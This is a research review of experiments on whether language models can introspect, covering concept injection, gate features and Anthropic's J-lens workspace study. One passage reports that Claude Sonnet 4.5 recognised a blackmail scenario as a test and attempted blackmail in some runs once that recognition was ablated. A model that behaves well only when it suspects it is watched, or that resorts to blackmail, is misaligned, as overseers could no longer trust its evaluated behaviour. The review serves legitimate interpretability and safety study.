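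They also kept only the adapter parts that mattered most for one task and tested them on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same fraction of the adapter's effect. This is good evidence that choice and report have a common cause, unlike in the addition case, where there is no sign of one. The test can distinguish groups of models, but the scores overlap too much to classify a single model reliably. The model may also be recalling what it learned about Prometheus, which it could do without observing its own decision.

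### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training doesn't reward accurate explanations, so researchers can try rewarding them directly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what a feature represents, what an intervention on an activation would change, and which parts of a prompt influenced an answer, using the results of interpretability methods as the correct answers. Models generally explained themselves better than other models did, and Atkinson and colleagues note that training a model to explain itself also took much less data.

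This gives a model an advantage in explaining its own internals. The advantage may come from familiarity with the format, since a model's later layers already work with activations like the ones it has to explain. The explanations are also only as good as the methods that supplied the correct answers, because training on wrong feature labels would teach a model to repeat them.

### When the answer is a number

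A model can give a rating without putting a computation into words, but the ratings that Martorell and Bianchi collected barely reflected a model's emotional state before the question. Their probes read a whole reply before the question but only a single token after it. To check whether this mismatch explained the result, Martorell and Bianchi also read the token in the same position after the user's real next message. The ratings were just as unrelated to that reading, so the difference comes from the question and not from the number of tokens read.

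They also asked each model to rate how the user seemed. A self-rating that depended on access the model has only to itself should differ clearly from its rating of someone else. Self-ratings were almost as closely associated with ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) as with ratings of "the assistant" in the third person (0.31 to 0.44). For focus, they were more closely associated with ratings of the user.

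The four self-ratings tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.23, but the average correlation among the probe readings before the question was −0.10. The models may have been rating how the conversation was going overall, which they could judge from the text.

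## Can a model detect a change made to its own activations?

In concept injection, researchers add a concept they have chosen to a model's activations, without changing the text of the prompt, and then ask the model whether it notices anything. Because they chose the concept, they know the right answer, which they have no independent way of knowing when a model rates its own mood.

Lindsey introduced the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) and ran it on nine Claude models. Anthropic first published the study in October 2025.

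### How the test works

Lindsey gave each model the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply. He did this for 50 test words, such as "dust" and "poetry", and for 100 baseline words. The vector for a concept c is

v_c = h(c) − (average of h over the baseline words)

Subtracting the average removes what these requests have in common. He then steered the same layer with this vector during a different conversation, at a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8.

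In that conversation, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and will do so on half the trials. The model answers "Ok", and the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues through the model's reply.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect a thought before naming the concept. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then changed its answer. By then, it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

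### Hits, false alarms and correct names

A single success rate can hide very different behaviour. Here are invented results for three models, each with 100 injected and 100 clean trials:

| Trial and answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected: "yes", right concept | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Injected: "yes", wrong concept or none | 10 | 25 | 38 |
| Injected: "no" | 70 | 55 | 60 |
| Clean: "yes" | 0 | 45 | 0 |
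| Clean: "no" | 100 | 55 | 100 |

Model A has a hit rate of 30%, no false alarms and a correct-naming rate of 20%. Model B names the concept correctly just as often, but it says "yes" in 45% of trials whether or not a concept was injected, so its "yes" carries no information about whether there was an injection. It may name the right concept only because steering makes a model talk about that concept. Model C detects more injections than model A and raises no false alarms, but it almost never names the concept correctly.

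### What Claude reported

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected concept and named it correctly in about 20% of trials at the best setting, a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the released Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

Each setting had only 50 trials, so 20% is about ten successes, with a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Lindsey also picked the best setting after trying many, which tends to inflate the result. But in a later test, Opus 4.1 had some success with every category of word, and the most success with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

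The model usually failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones dominated its reply. After a strong injection of "dust", it described a speck of dust as if it could see one. Injection strengths can't be compared between studies, because researchers scale their vectors differently. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), for instance, first scales each vector to length one.

The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. In successful trials, the model often added that the thought felt intrusive or out of place, details the experiment cannot confirm.

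### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. Internality: this influence does not pass through text the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents a fact about its own state, and doesn't just turn the state directly into words.

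A claim a model learned in training, such as that it is a transformer, can be accurate without being grounded. Internality is closely related to privileged access.

The fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because of the push. That answer is accurate and grounded, but the model could give it without recognising anything about its own state. Asking whether the model notices an injected thought is a better test. A vector for "bread" has no obvious connection to the answer "yes", so some further step has to turn the unusual activation into that answer. Lindsey considers this indirect evidence and did not find the metacognitive representation itself.

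### Thoughts, text and intentions

In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. He then asked it either to say what word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. Opus 4.1 could often do both, so the injection had not overwritten the text. All the models did well above chance, but the injection may make a model more likely to say the word without the model recognizing that anything has changed.

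In the third experiment, Lindsey did not mention injection to the model. He asked it which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it.

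Injecting a random concept did not have the same effect, nor did injecting "bread" after the filled-in answer. The model therefore seems to check an answer partly against its activations from before that answer. This experiment is closer to ordinary use than the first, since people write words into a model's replies to get around its training. The effect was strongest when the concept was injected slightly over halfway through the model, and injecting it at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts had no effect. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably have different mechanisms.

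Finally, Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations were more similar to the aquarium vector when he told them to think about aquariums than when he told them not to, but the similarity was often above baseline in both cases. In Opus 4.1, this representation faded by the last layer, so it had little effect on the model's words. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction. This shows that models have some control over their internal states, but Lindsey notes that such control may not require introspection.

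### Do other models pass the test?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen3-235B detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama 3.1 405B detected between 4.3% and 31.7%. These rates exclude incoherent replies. Neither model raised a false alarm in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Both named the right concept much less often than they detected an injection, with Qwen reaching at most 13.9% of trials and Llama 12.9%.

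Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that Gemma 3 27B detected about 39% of injections across 500 concepts. They report no false alarms across diverse prompts, but the model did give false alarms when the prompt did not mention injection, hinted at how an injection might feel, or presented the conversation as a story.

The ability to detect an injected thought depends on post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma reported a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one, so its reports did not distinguish the two. The Claude models that Lindsey tested without post-training failed in a similar way.

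To find out which part of post-training matters, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers then ran their own training on the copy from the stage before:

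| Training | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 points |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 points |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 points |

The gain therefore depended on the comparison between good and bad answers, and the training data didn't need to cover any particular subject. Much of the gain seems to come from learning to say "no" reliably when the activations haven't been changed, since the untrained models already said "yes" often enough.

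### A default "no" that an injection can switch off

Using transcoders, Macar and colleagues found features in Gemma that fit this explanation. These features, which they call gate features, are most active without an injection and promote the answer "No". An injection makes them less active, whichever way it pushes the activations along a direction.

A single earlier feature can't produce this pattern, because it responds to a push one way and not the other. Two can. In this simplified example, s is the strength of the push:

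gate = ReLU(10 − 2 ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(−s))

The gate is 10 when s is 0 and falls to 2 when s is 4 or −4. Without the last term, a push of −4 would leave it at 10. In Gemma, a huge number of features in the layers just after the injection play the same role as the two inner terms. These "evidence carriers" each contribute a little, and some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms in the case of "granite".

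When the researchers reset the top gate features to their values from a trial without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injected trial into one without an injection, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of cases. The gates therefore strongly affect the model's report but don't fully determine it.

Naming the concept works differently from detecting it. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model fill in the concept, resetting the gates reduced the rate of correct names only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Attention's role in detection is less clear, since no single attention head made much difference.

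### A signal that fades before the answer

A model can also carry information about an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with an added vector only while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model about it. The researchers had fixed the text of the first reply, so the text gave no evidence of the injection. Information about it remained only in the keys and values the attention heads had stored for the earlier tokens.

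By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The logit lens showed a strong "yes" signal around layer 60 of 64, which faded in the last few layers. Lederman and Mahowald found similar suppression in their larger models, even on trials where the answer was "no".

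The prompt has a large effect on accuracy, but not simply because it gives the model correct information about itself. The highest accuracy, 84%, came from combining meaningless filler text with a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed especially salient. The document gave 70% with the original question. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

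### Finding where the change was

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test than a yes-or-no question. The prompt contains ten labelled tokens, and the researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model has to give the label of the token where the concept was injected, or answer "none". The researchers score only the first token of the answer, so they need no grader and the model can't infer the injection from text it has already written.

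| Model | Right position, injected trials | "None", clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The results are averages over six ways of labelling the tokens, some of which worked badly. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of clean trials. The researchers also used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in a preliminary test, so results for an average concept would probably be worse.

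Zou and colleagues traced the model's answer to two groups of attention heads. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" influence whether the model reports a position. Resetting their outputs to those of a clean run made the model answer "none" more often. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help select the position. When the researchers redirected these heads' attention to a different candidate, that candidate became the most common answer, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

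The gate heads differ from the gate features that Macar and colleagues found, despite their similar names. The gate features are in MLP layers and promote "No". The tasks also differ. To say where a change occurred, a model must somehow retrieve information from that position, which is what attention heads do. Nobody has shown that the two circuits are parts of one mechanism.

### Does steering just produce "yes"?

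An injection might make a model say "yes" to any question, perhaps by making it less certain. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The share of "yes" answers did not rise. He also changed the original prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections, so it wasn't claiming detection just to be able to mention the concept.

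*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested injected thoughts in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at eight layers and five strengths. Injection shifted the model's answer to the introspection question almost exactly as much as its answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.999. A "yes" from this model about injected thoughts is therefore not evidence of introspection.

Unrelated questions may also be too easy a control. Lederman and Mahowald asked questions that more closely resembled the original prompt. At many injection layers, a Qwen model was as likely to say that *another* model had an injected thought as to say that it had one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting, it claimed to have an injected thought more often than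 it made any of these other claims, so some of the effect remains. But a detection rate from a layer where nobody has run such controls could be mostly bias.

Another result is hard to explain as a push towards "yes". If adding a vector pushes a model towards "yes" along a single direction, adding the opposite vector should push it away. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between the two concepts in both directions. For 23.3% of pairs, Gemma detected the injection in both directions.

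The task with ten positions is a stronger control, because a bias toward saying "yes" does not help a model choose between positions. Llama 3.1 8B did far better than chance on it, although it had failed the yes-or-no test completely. The information was evidently present in the model, and the yes-or-no question was a bad way to elicit it. A general bias could still make the model name some position instead of "none", which may be why Llama raised so many false alarms.

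### Does the model know what was injected?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. If a model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should be related to that concept, but 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Both models favoured common, concrete and pleasant words whatever concept the researchers had injected.

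The researchers then tried to change naming without changing detection. In one experiment, they replaced the model's "Ok" with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". This improved naming more than detection at every layer. In another, they stopped the injection just before the reply began. Detection stayed much the same, but the model mentioned the concept less often if the injection had been in the middle or later layers. Correct guesses tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones, possibly because steering needed time to overcome the model's default guess of "apple".

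The best evidence on the other side comes from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who removed the vector before questioning the model. They gave the model a list of nine concepts and used the logit lens to see which one it favoured. With the best of their 24 prompts, the readings carried 1.66 bits of information about the right concept, out of the 3.17 needed to identify it perfectly. The model nearly always picked out "programming" and never "cats" or "bread".

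This shows that information about the concept lasts after the injection ends. Lederman and Mahowald reply that it doesn't show that the model recognizes the concept, because an earlier injection could leave one word more likely than the others. Neither study undermines the evidence for detection. Lindsey also considers it less surprising that the model names the concept than that it detects the injection, since steered models usually talk about the concept anyway. The 20% success rate is therefore better evidence that Opus could detect an injection than that it could identify the injected concept by introspection.

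### An intervention, or only something unusual?

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual in every trial with an injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates the injection from the unusual state by adding a condition called "gaslight". In this condition, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. The researchers do not change the activations directly.

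Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B both passed the original test, but when the only options were "injection" and "no intervention", they often labelled the gaslight trials as injections. Neither option describes a manipulative prompt, so Singh and colleagues added a third option for manipulation through the text. Llama did little better than chance, mostly choosing "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also failed. These models can't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a strange instruction.

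Odd text does not always lead the models to a wrong answer. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok" with "Bread" and injected nothing, their models never produced a report of a detected thought. Zou and colleagues put the concept's name at one of the ten positions without injecting the concept, and the models rarely chose that position. But a single out-of-place word is a much milder manipulation than an instruction to be obsessed, so these controls only narrow the objection.

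Zou and colleagues also reject the assumption behind it. They argue that detecting an anomaly *is* introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it in the right way. Singh and colleagues are stricter and require the model to represent something about its own representations. Their example is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a vector exceeds a threshold. It would be accurate, grounded and internal, but few people would call it self-monitoring. Even a model that passed their three-way test might work like this.

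The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. The experiments support the claim that some models respond to unusual internal states and can report that something is abnormal. They don't show that the models know the cause, and the circuits found so far could be elaborate versions of the threshold program.

### Does training help, and does it transfer?

Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations on every trial, with or without an injection. They trained it with 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and detection with the concept correctly named rose by 54.7, still without false alarms. Because the vector is always the same, it carries no information about whether a trial includes an injection. Gemma must already have had that information, and the vector seems to make it more likely to report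 it. Weakening a model's tendency to refuse can also raise detection, but sometimes increases false alarms.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also improve detection. Macar and colleagues cite a study by Rivera and Africa in which a trained model detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* trains small models and evaluates them with two tests on which a general bias towards answering "yes" does not help.

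These high scores show that the skill carries over to new concepts, but researchers inject those concepts in the same way as the training concepts. Rivera and Africa found that their training made the model turn different injected vectors towards one shared "detection" direction. That would help a model notice steering but might not help it report whether it is uncertain or why it chose an answer. Singh and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their study because training may add a mechanism for the task without revealing anything about a general ability. Macar and colleagues say it is uncertain whether better reports of injections predict reliable reports about other internal states, such as deception.

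Training can improve a model's reports about a state that nobody injected, if the training targets that state. Lindsey describes a study in which Plunkett and colleagues taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using random weights. The models could report the weights, and further training made the reports more accurate. But they may have been recalling a stored fact, as with the preferences that Atkinson and colleagues trained into Qwen3. To test whether training on injected concepts improves reports about other states, researchers could train a model only on those concepts. They could then ask it about a state that arises by itself and can be measured separately, such as which of two rhymes it has planned for the next line.

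## Which of its internal contents can a model report?

Injection experiments test whether a model can report a concept that researchers have put into its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, examines which of the model's own contents it could report. The researchers looked for directions in the activations that make a model more likely to say particular words, then tested whether the model also uses those directions when it isn't saying the words. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

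The comparison in the title comes from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, outside awareness. Information becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action when it enters a shared "workspace" that many of these processes can read. Philosophers call this availability access consciousness. The researchers' experiments concern only access, and they take no position on the separate question of whether it comes with subjective experience.

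### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect what the model says. Let h(ℓ, t) be the residual stream after layer ℓ at token position t, and h(final, t′) the residual stream at the end of the model, at the same position or a later one. The lens uses the matrix

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average runs over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens that resemble the model's training data. To read an activation h, researchers compute

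lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. With J(ℓ) left out, this is the logit lens.

Averaging over many texts separates what a direction generally means from its effect in one prompt. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the direction that represents a spider makes "8" more likely. In most other texts it has no effect on "8", but it may lead the model to mention a spider. Suppose the effect on "8" is 5 in one text out of 100 and zero in the rest, while the effect on "spider" is 1 in half the texts and zero in the other half. The averages are 0.05 and 0.5, so the lens labels the direction "spider".

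For a worked example, take a model with a two-number residual stream and three words. Suppose that at some layer J turns (a, b) into (2b, a), so the activation (1, 3) becomes (6, 1). Without the rescaling step, the scores are:

| Word | Row of W_U | J-lens vector | J-lens score | Logit-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| ant | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| animal | (0.5, 1) | (1, 1) | 4 | 3.5 |

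Each J-lens vector is a row of W_U multiplied by J, and its dot product with the original activation gives the score. The logit lens ranks "animal" first because it does not account for the change of coordinates between this layer and the final layer.

A real vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the same activation can be a sum of lens vectors in many ways. Here, (1, 3) is 1.5 times "spider" plus "ant", but also "spider" plus "animal". Without limits on the sums, the lens vectors could reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore define the J-space as all the points

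c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …

where the v's are J-lens vectors, no c is negative, and at most k of them are above zero. They usually set k to 25 or less. With k = 1, the closest point to (1, 3) is 1.5 times "spider", or (0, 3). That is the activation's J-space component. The researchers call the remainder, here (1, 0), the non-J-space component. In this tiny example the remainder happens to equal the "ant" vector, which was left out only because k = 1 allows a single vector.

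### Report and control

The basic intervention, a swap, exchanges an activation's values along two lens vectors and leaves the rest unchanged. In the test of self-report, Claude silently chose an item from one of 14 categories and then named it. In one trial, "Soccer" ranked high on the J-lens just before the answer, and swapping it with "Rugby" made Claude say it had thought of rugby.

This result is unsurprising, since the researchers had defined the lens vectors by their effect on words. For a more demanding test, they used concept vectors made without the lens, following the same method as Lindsey's injection experiments. They split each vector into its J-space component, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder, then scaled both parts to the same size and used them for swaps. The J-space component put the new item among Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared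 with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to zero when the researchers also kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

They repeated the comparison with injected thoughts and got a similar result. In these trials they began Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the test measured only whether Claude could name the concept. With nothing injected, Claude's most likely answer was "elephant", and that word was already near the top of the J-lens while Claude read the question. The activations therefore showed a source for the default guess, and the same may be true of "apple" in Qwen. The researchers also found that a small group of attention heads, the top 1% in the relevant layers, copies J-space content from one position to another. Ablating these heads cut the rate of correct names from 54% to 9%, while ablating random heads did not lower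 it.

To test whether Claude could control its internal contents, the researchers told it to think about something while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". When the subject was citrus fruits, the J-lens showed "orange" in the middle of "crookedly". When Claude had to work out 3² − 2, the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Without the instruction, the target words almost never appeared.

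Much of this effect is priming, because just mentioning the subject in the prompt worked almost as well as telling Claude to concentrate on it. Telling Claude not to think about the subject also made little difference. But calling the subject irrelevant to the task kept it out much more often, so Claude seems better at leaving a concept out than at deliberately bringing one in.

Another experiment shows that instructions change the J-space without changing everything else. The researchers asked Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. The J-lens score for "python" rose by several standard deviations, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, moved by no more than about one. Real Python code and the equivalent examples in three other categories moved such probes by three to six standard deviations.

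Another result looks like self-monitoring. When the researchers told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge or some other subject, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the top five on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%. Neither appeared when they told it to think about the subject, and both were much rarer before post-training. The words may reflect Claude's failure to suppress the thought, but suppression failed on nearly every trial, so they could equally be a response to the instruction.

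### Reasoning with words it doesn't say

For the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the numbers. This suggests that the "spider" vector doesn't work only because it overlaps with the vector for "8", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth. The researchers also built probes for the unstated concept without using the lens. Swapping the probes' J-space components changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainders changed it in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

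The J-lens also showed Claude planning a rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", Claude planned "fight" and ended the next line with "coming fight". Replacing the planned word with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. Changing a planned rhyme had the same effect in another Claude model, though this result is a single example.

When Claude does arithmetic, its J-space seems to contain intermediate results but not the steps that produce them. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 rise to the top of the J-lens one after another. Swapping 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) the most likely answer, so Claude uses the intermediate result. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, and 21 seems to enter the J-space already computed. If reports draw on the J-space, Claude could report that it reached 21 without having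 access to how it did the addition. This would fit Haiku's false claim that it "carried the 1", although nobody has tested that explanation directly.

### One concept, several uses

A workspace should let many processes use the same piece of information. To test this, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

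Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the swap's strength raised the count to 101. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with numbers, so the evidence for general reuse is good for countries and poor for numbers. Failures were most common when the original concept started with a weak J-lens score. Claude may represent small numbers along directions that don't match the words for them, or it may calculate with them outside the J-space.

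### What works without the J-space?

The researchers expected routine processing to bypass the J-space. They gave Claude passages in various languages and swapped the name of the language. When "Spanish" became "French", Claude called the passage French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

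When Claude only had to continue a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in the right places, but the character count did not appear on the J-lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared on the lens, and Claude answered 46. When they swapped numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, Claude answered 65 but still broke lines in the same places. A model can therefore use information it cannot currently report, and make that information reportable when a question requires it.

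The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every token, they removed the ten most active lens vectors, except those for words the intact model was likely to output next. They tested this on 14 tasks, varying how many layers it covered.

| Almost unaffected | Well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Two-step questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Trivia questions |
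| Extracting an answer from a passage | Summarising and translating |
| Classifying sentiment | Completing analogies and decoding ciphers |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Writing sonnets |

Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero with the widest range. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when Claude could write out its steps, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

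The researchers interpret the two columns as automatic and flexible processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The trivia result doesn't fit that description well. The columns also differ in the kind of answer they require, which may matter as much. In the first, Claude chooses from a few options or copies from the prompt, while in the second it mostly has to produce words that aren't in the prompt. Removing directions tied to words might hurt the second kind of task more, even if both took the same amount of reasoning.

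### Where it operates and how much it holds

The researchers number layers by depth, from 0 to 100. Before about layer 38, J-lens readings are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they show concepts that persist over several tokens. In the last few layers, they show the next word instead. Early readings may be noisy because nothing reportable has formed yet, or because the lens works badly that far from the output.

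A concept's representation in this range of layers can matter more for one task than for another. The researchers gave Claude descriptions that implied a country without naming it, and asked it to name a different country. Ablating the implied country's lens vector in layers 38 to 54 made Claude name that country by mistake about five times as often. The same ablation hardly affected Claude's ability to name the implied country when asked to, so Claude seems to need the early representation to avoid naming the country but not to name it.

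Around 25 lens vectors are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Several vectors can belong to one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six remained on the J-lens at any point, and only one or two at a single layer. When the list contained 80 related words, nearly all appeared after Claude had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. The J-space was evidently representing the category rather than 80 separate items.

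### What a model could say but doesn't

A concept is "reportable" if a model could put it into words, whether or not it does. In the blackmail scenario, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. When the researchers ablated the lens vectors for these and similar words, the share of responses in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. Recognising the test was therefore part of why the model had behaved well, though it still refused in most runs after the ablation.

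A simple score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation" also largely agreed with the natural language autoencoder for Opus 4.6 about when the model was aware of being tested. It separated the positions the autoencoder had flagged from the others at 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. The two methods work differently, so their agreement makes it less likely that the suspicion was an artifact of the autoencoder. Both could still be responding to artificial-looking text.

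### Changing behaviour by training a reflection

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it *would* say in a situation should change how it behaves there, even if nobody asks it to say anything. The researchers tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They started Haiku on 10,000 tasks and cut each one off partway through.
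2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Haiku wrote a reflection with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles and trained Haiku to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone.

Training never rewarded better behaviour on the task, and nobody asked Haiku for a reflection during the evaluation. In one test, Haiku had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another test, Haiku's instructions contained a hidden order to mislead the user, and the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

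After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often on the J-lens as Haiku read these prompts. Ablating 176 such words raised the first score back to 0.22 and left the untrained model's score at 0.25. This is the best evidence that the trained words caused the improvement. The second test provides weaker evidence, because ablating 63 words raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 but also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

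Practice at saying something changed silent processing through the J-space, as the researchers' account predicted, so they take the result as support. But any training on thousands of ethical reflections might make a model more honest. Training a second model on the same reflections, paired with unrelated tasks, would help show whether the link between the situation and the reflection matters.

### Is the result built into the method?

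The most obvious criticism is that the researchers chose directions for their effect on speech and then found that the model can speak about them. They accept that this result is nearly true by construction. The definition doesn't guarantee that the same directions would carry intermediate steps, or that Claude could continue a Spanish passage without them, so those results are more informative.

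The problem does affect some of the other evidence. The researchers report that MLP blocks amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, which they interpret as a sign of broadcasting. But later layers are likely to amplify directions that have a large average effect on the output. The comparisons between J-space components and remainders have a similar weakness. A concept vector made by averaging activations picks up incidental properties of the prompts, so much of the remainder may have nothing to do with the concept.

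The lens is also limited to single tokens, so "blackmail" appears only as "black", and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. The researchers tried a variant that builds a vector for each of about 12,700 common words by averaging activations from passages where the word would come next. They used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven and to change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. The variant works about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but it sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate concept.

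The term "workspace" may also be too strong. Working memory, the temporary store that people use for a task in progress, would explain why Claude holds intermediate results and why the contents depend on the question. A global workspace also requires separate specialised processes that compete to put information into it and all receive what it contains. The researchers don't show that Claude has such processes, and they don't know what determines which contents enter the J-space. The country swaps are good evidence that several processes can read one representation. Working memory is an imperfect match too, because a transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens and doesn't need to keep it active.

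### What the brain has and Claude lacks

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. Their commentary on the study, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, calls the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They think the J-space makes information globally available, which is the first of their two requirements for a conscious machine. They see only preliminary signs of the second, self-monitoring.

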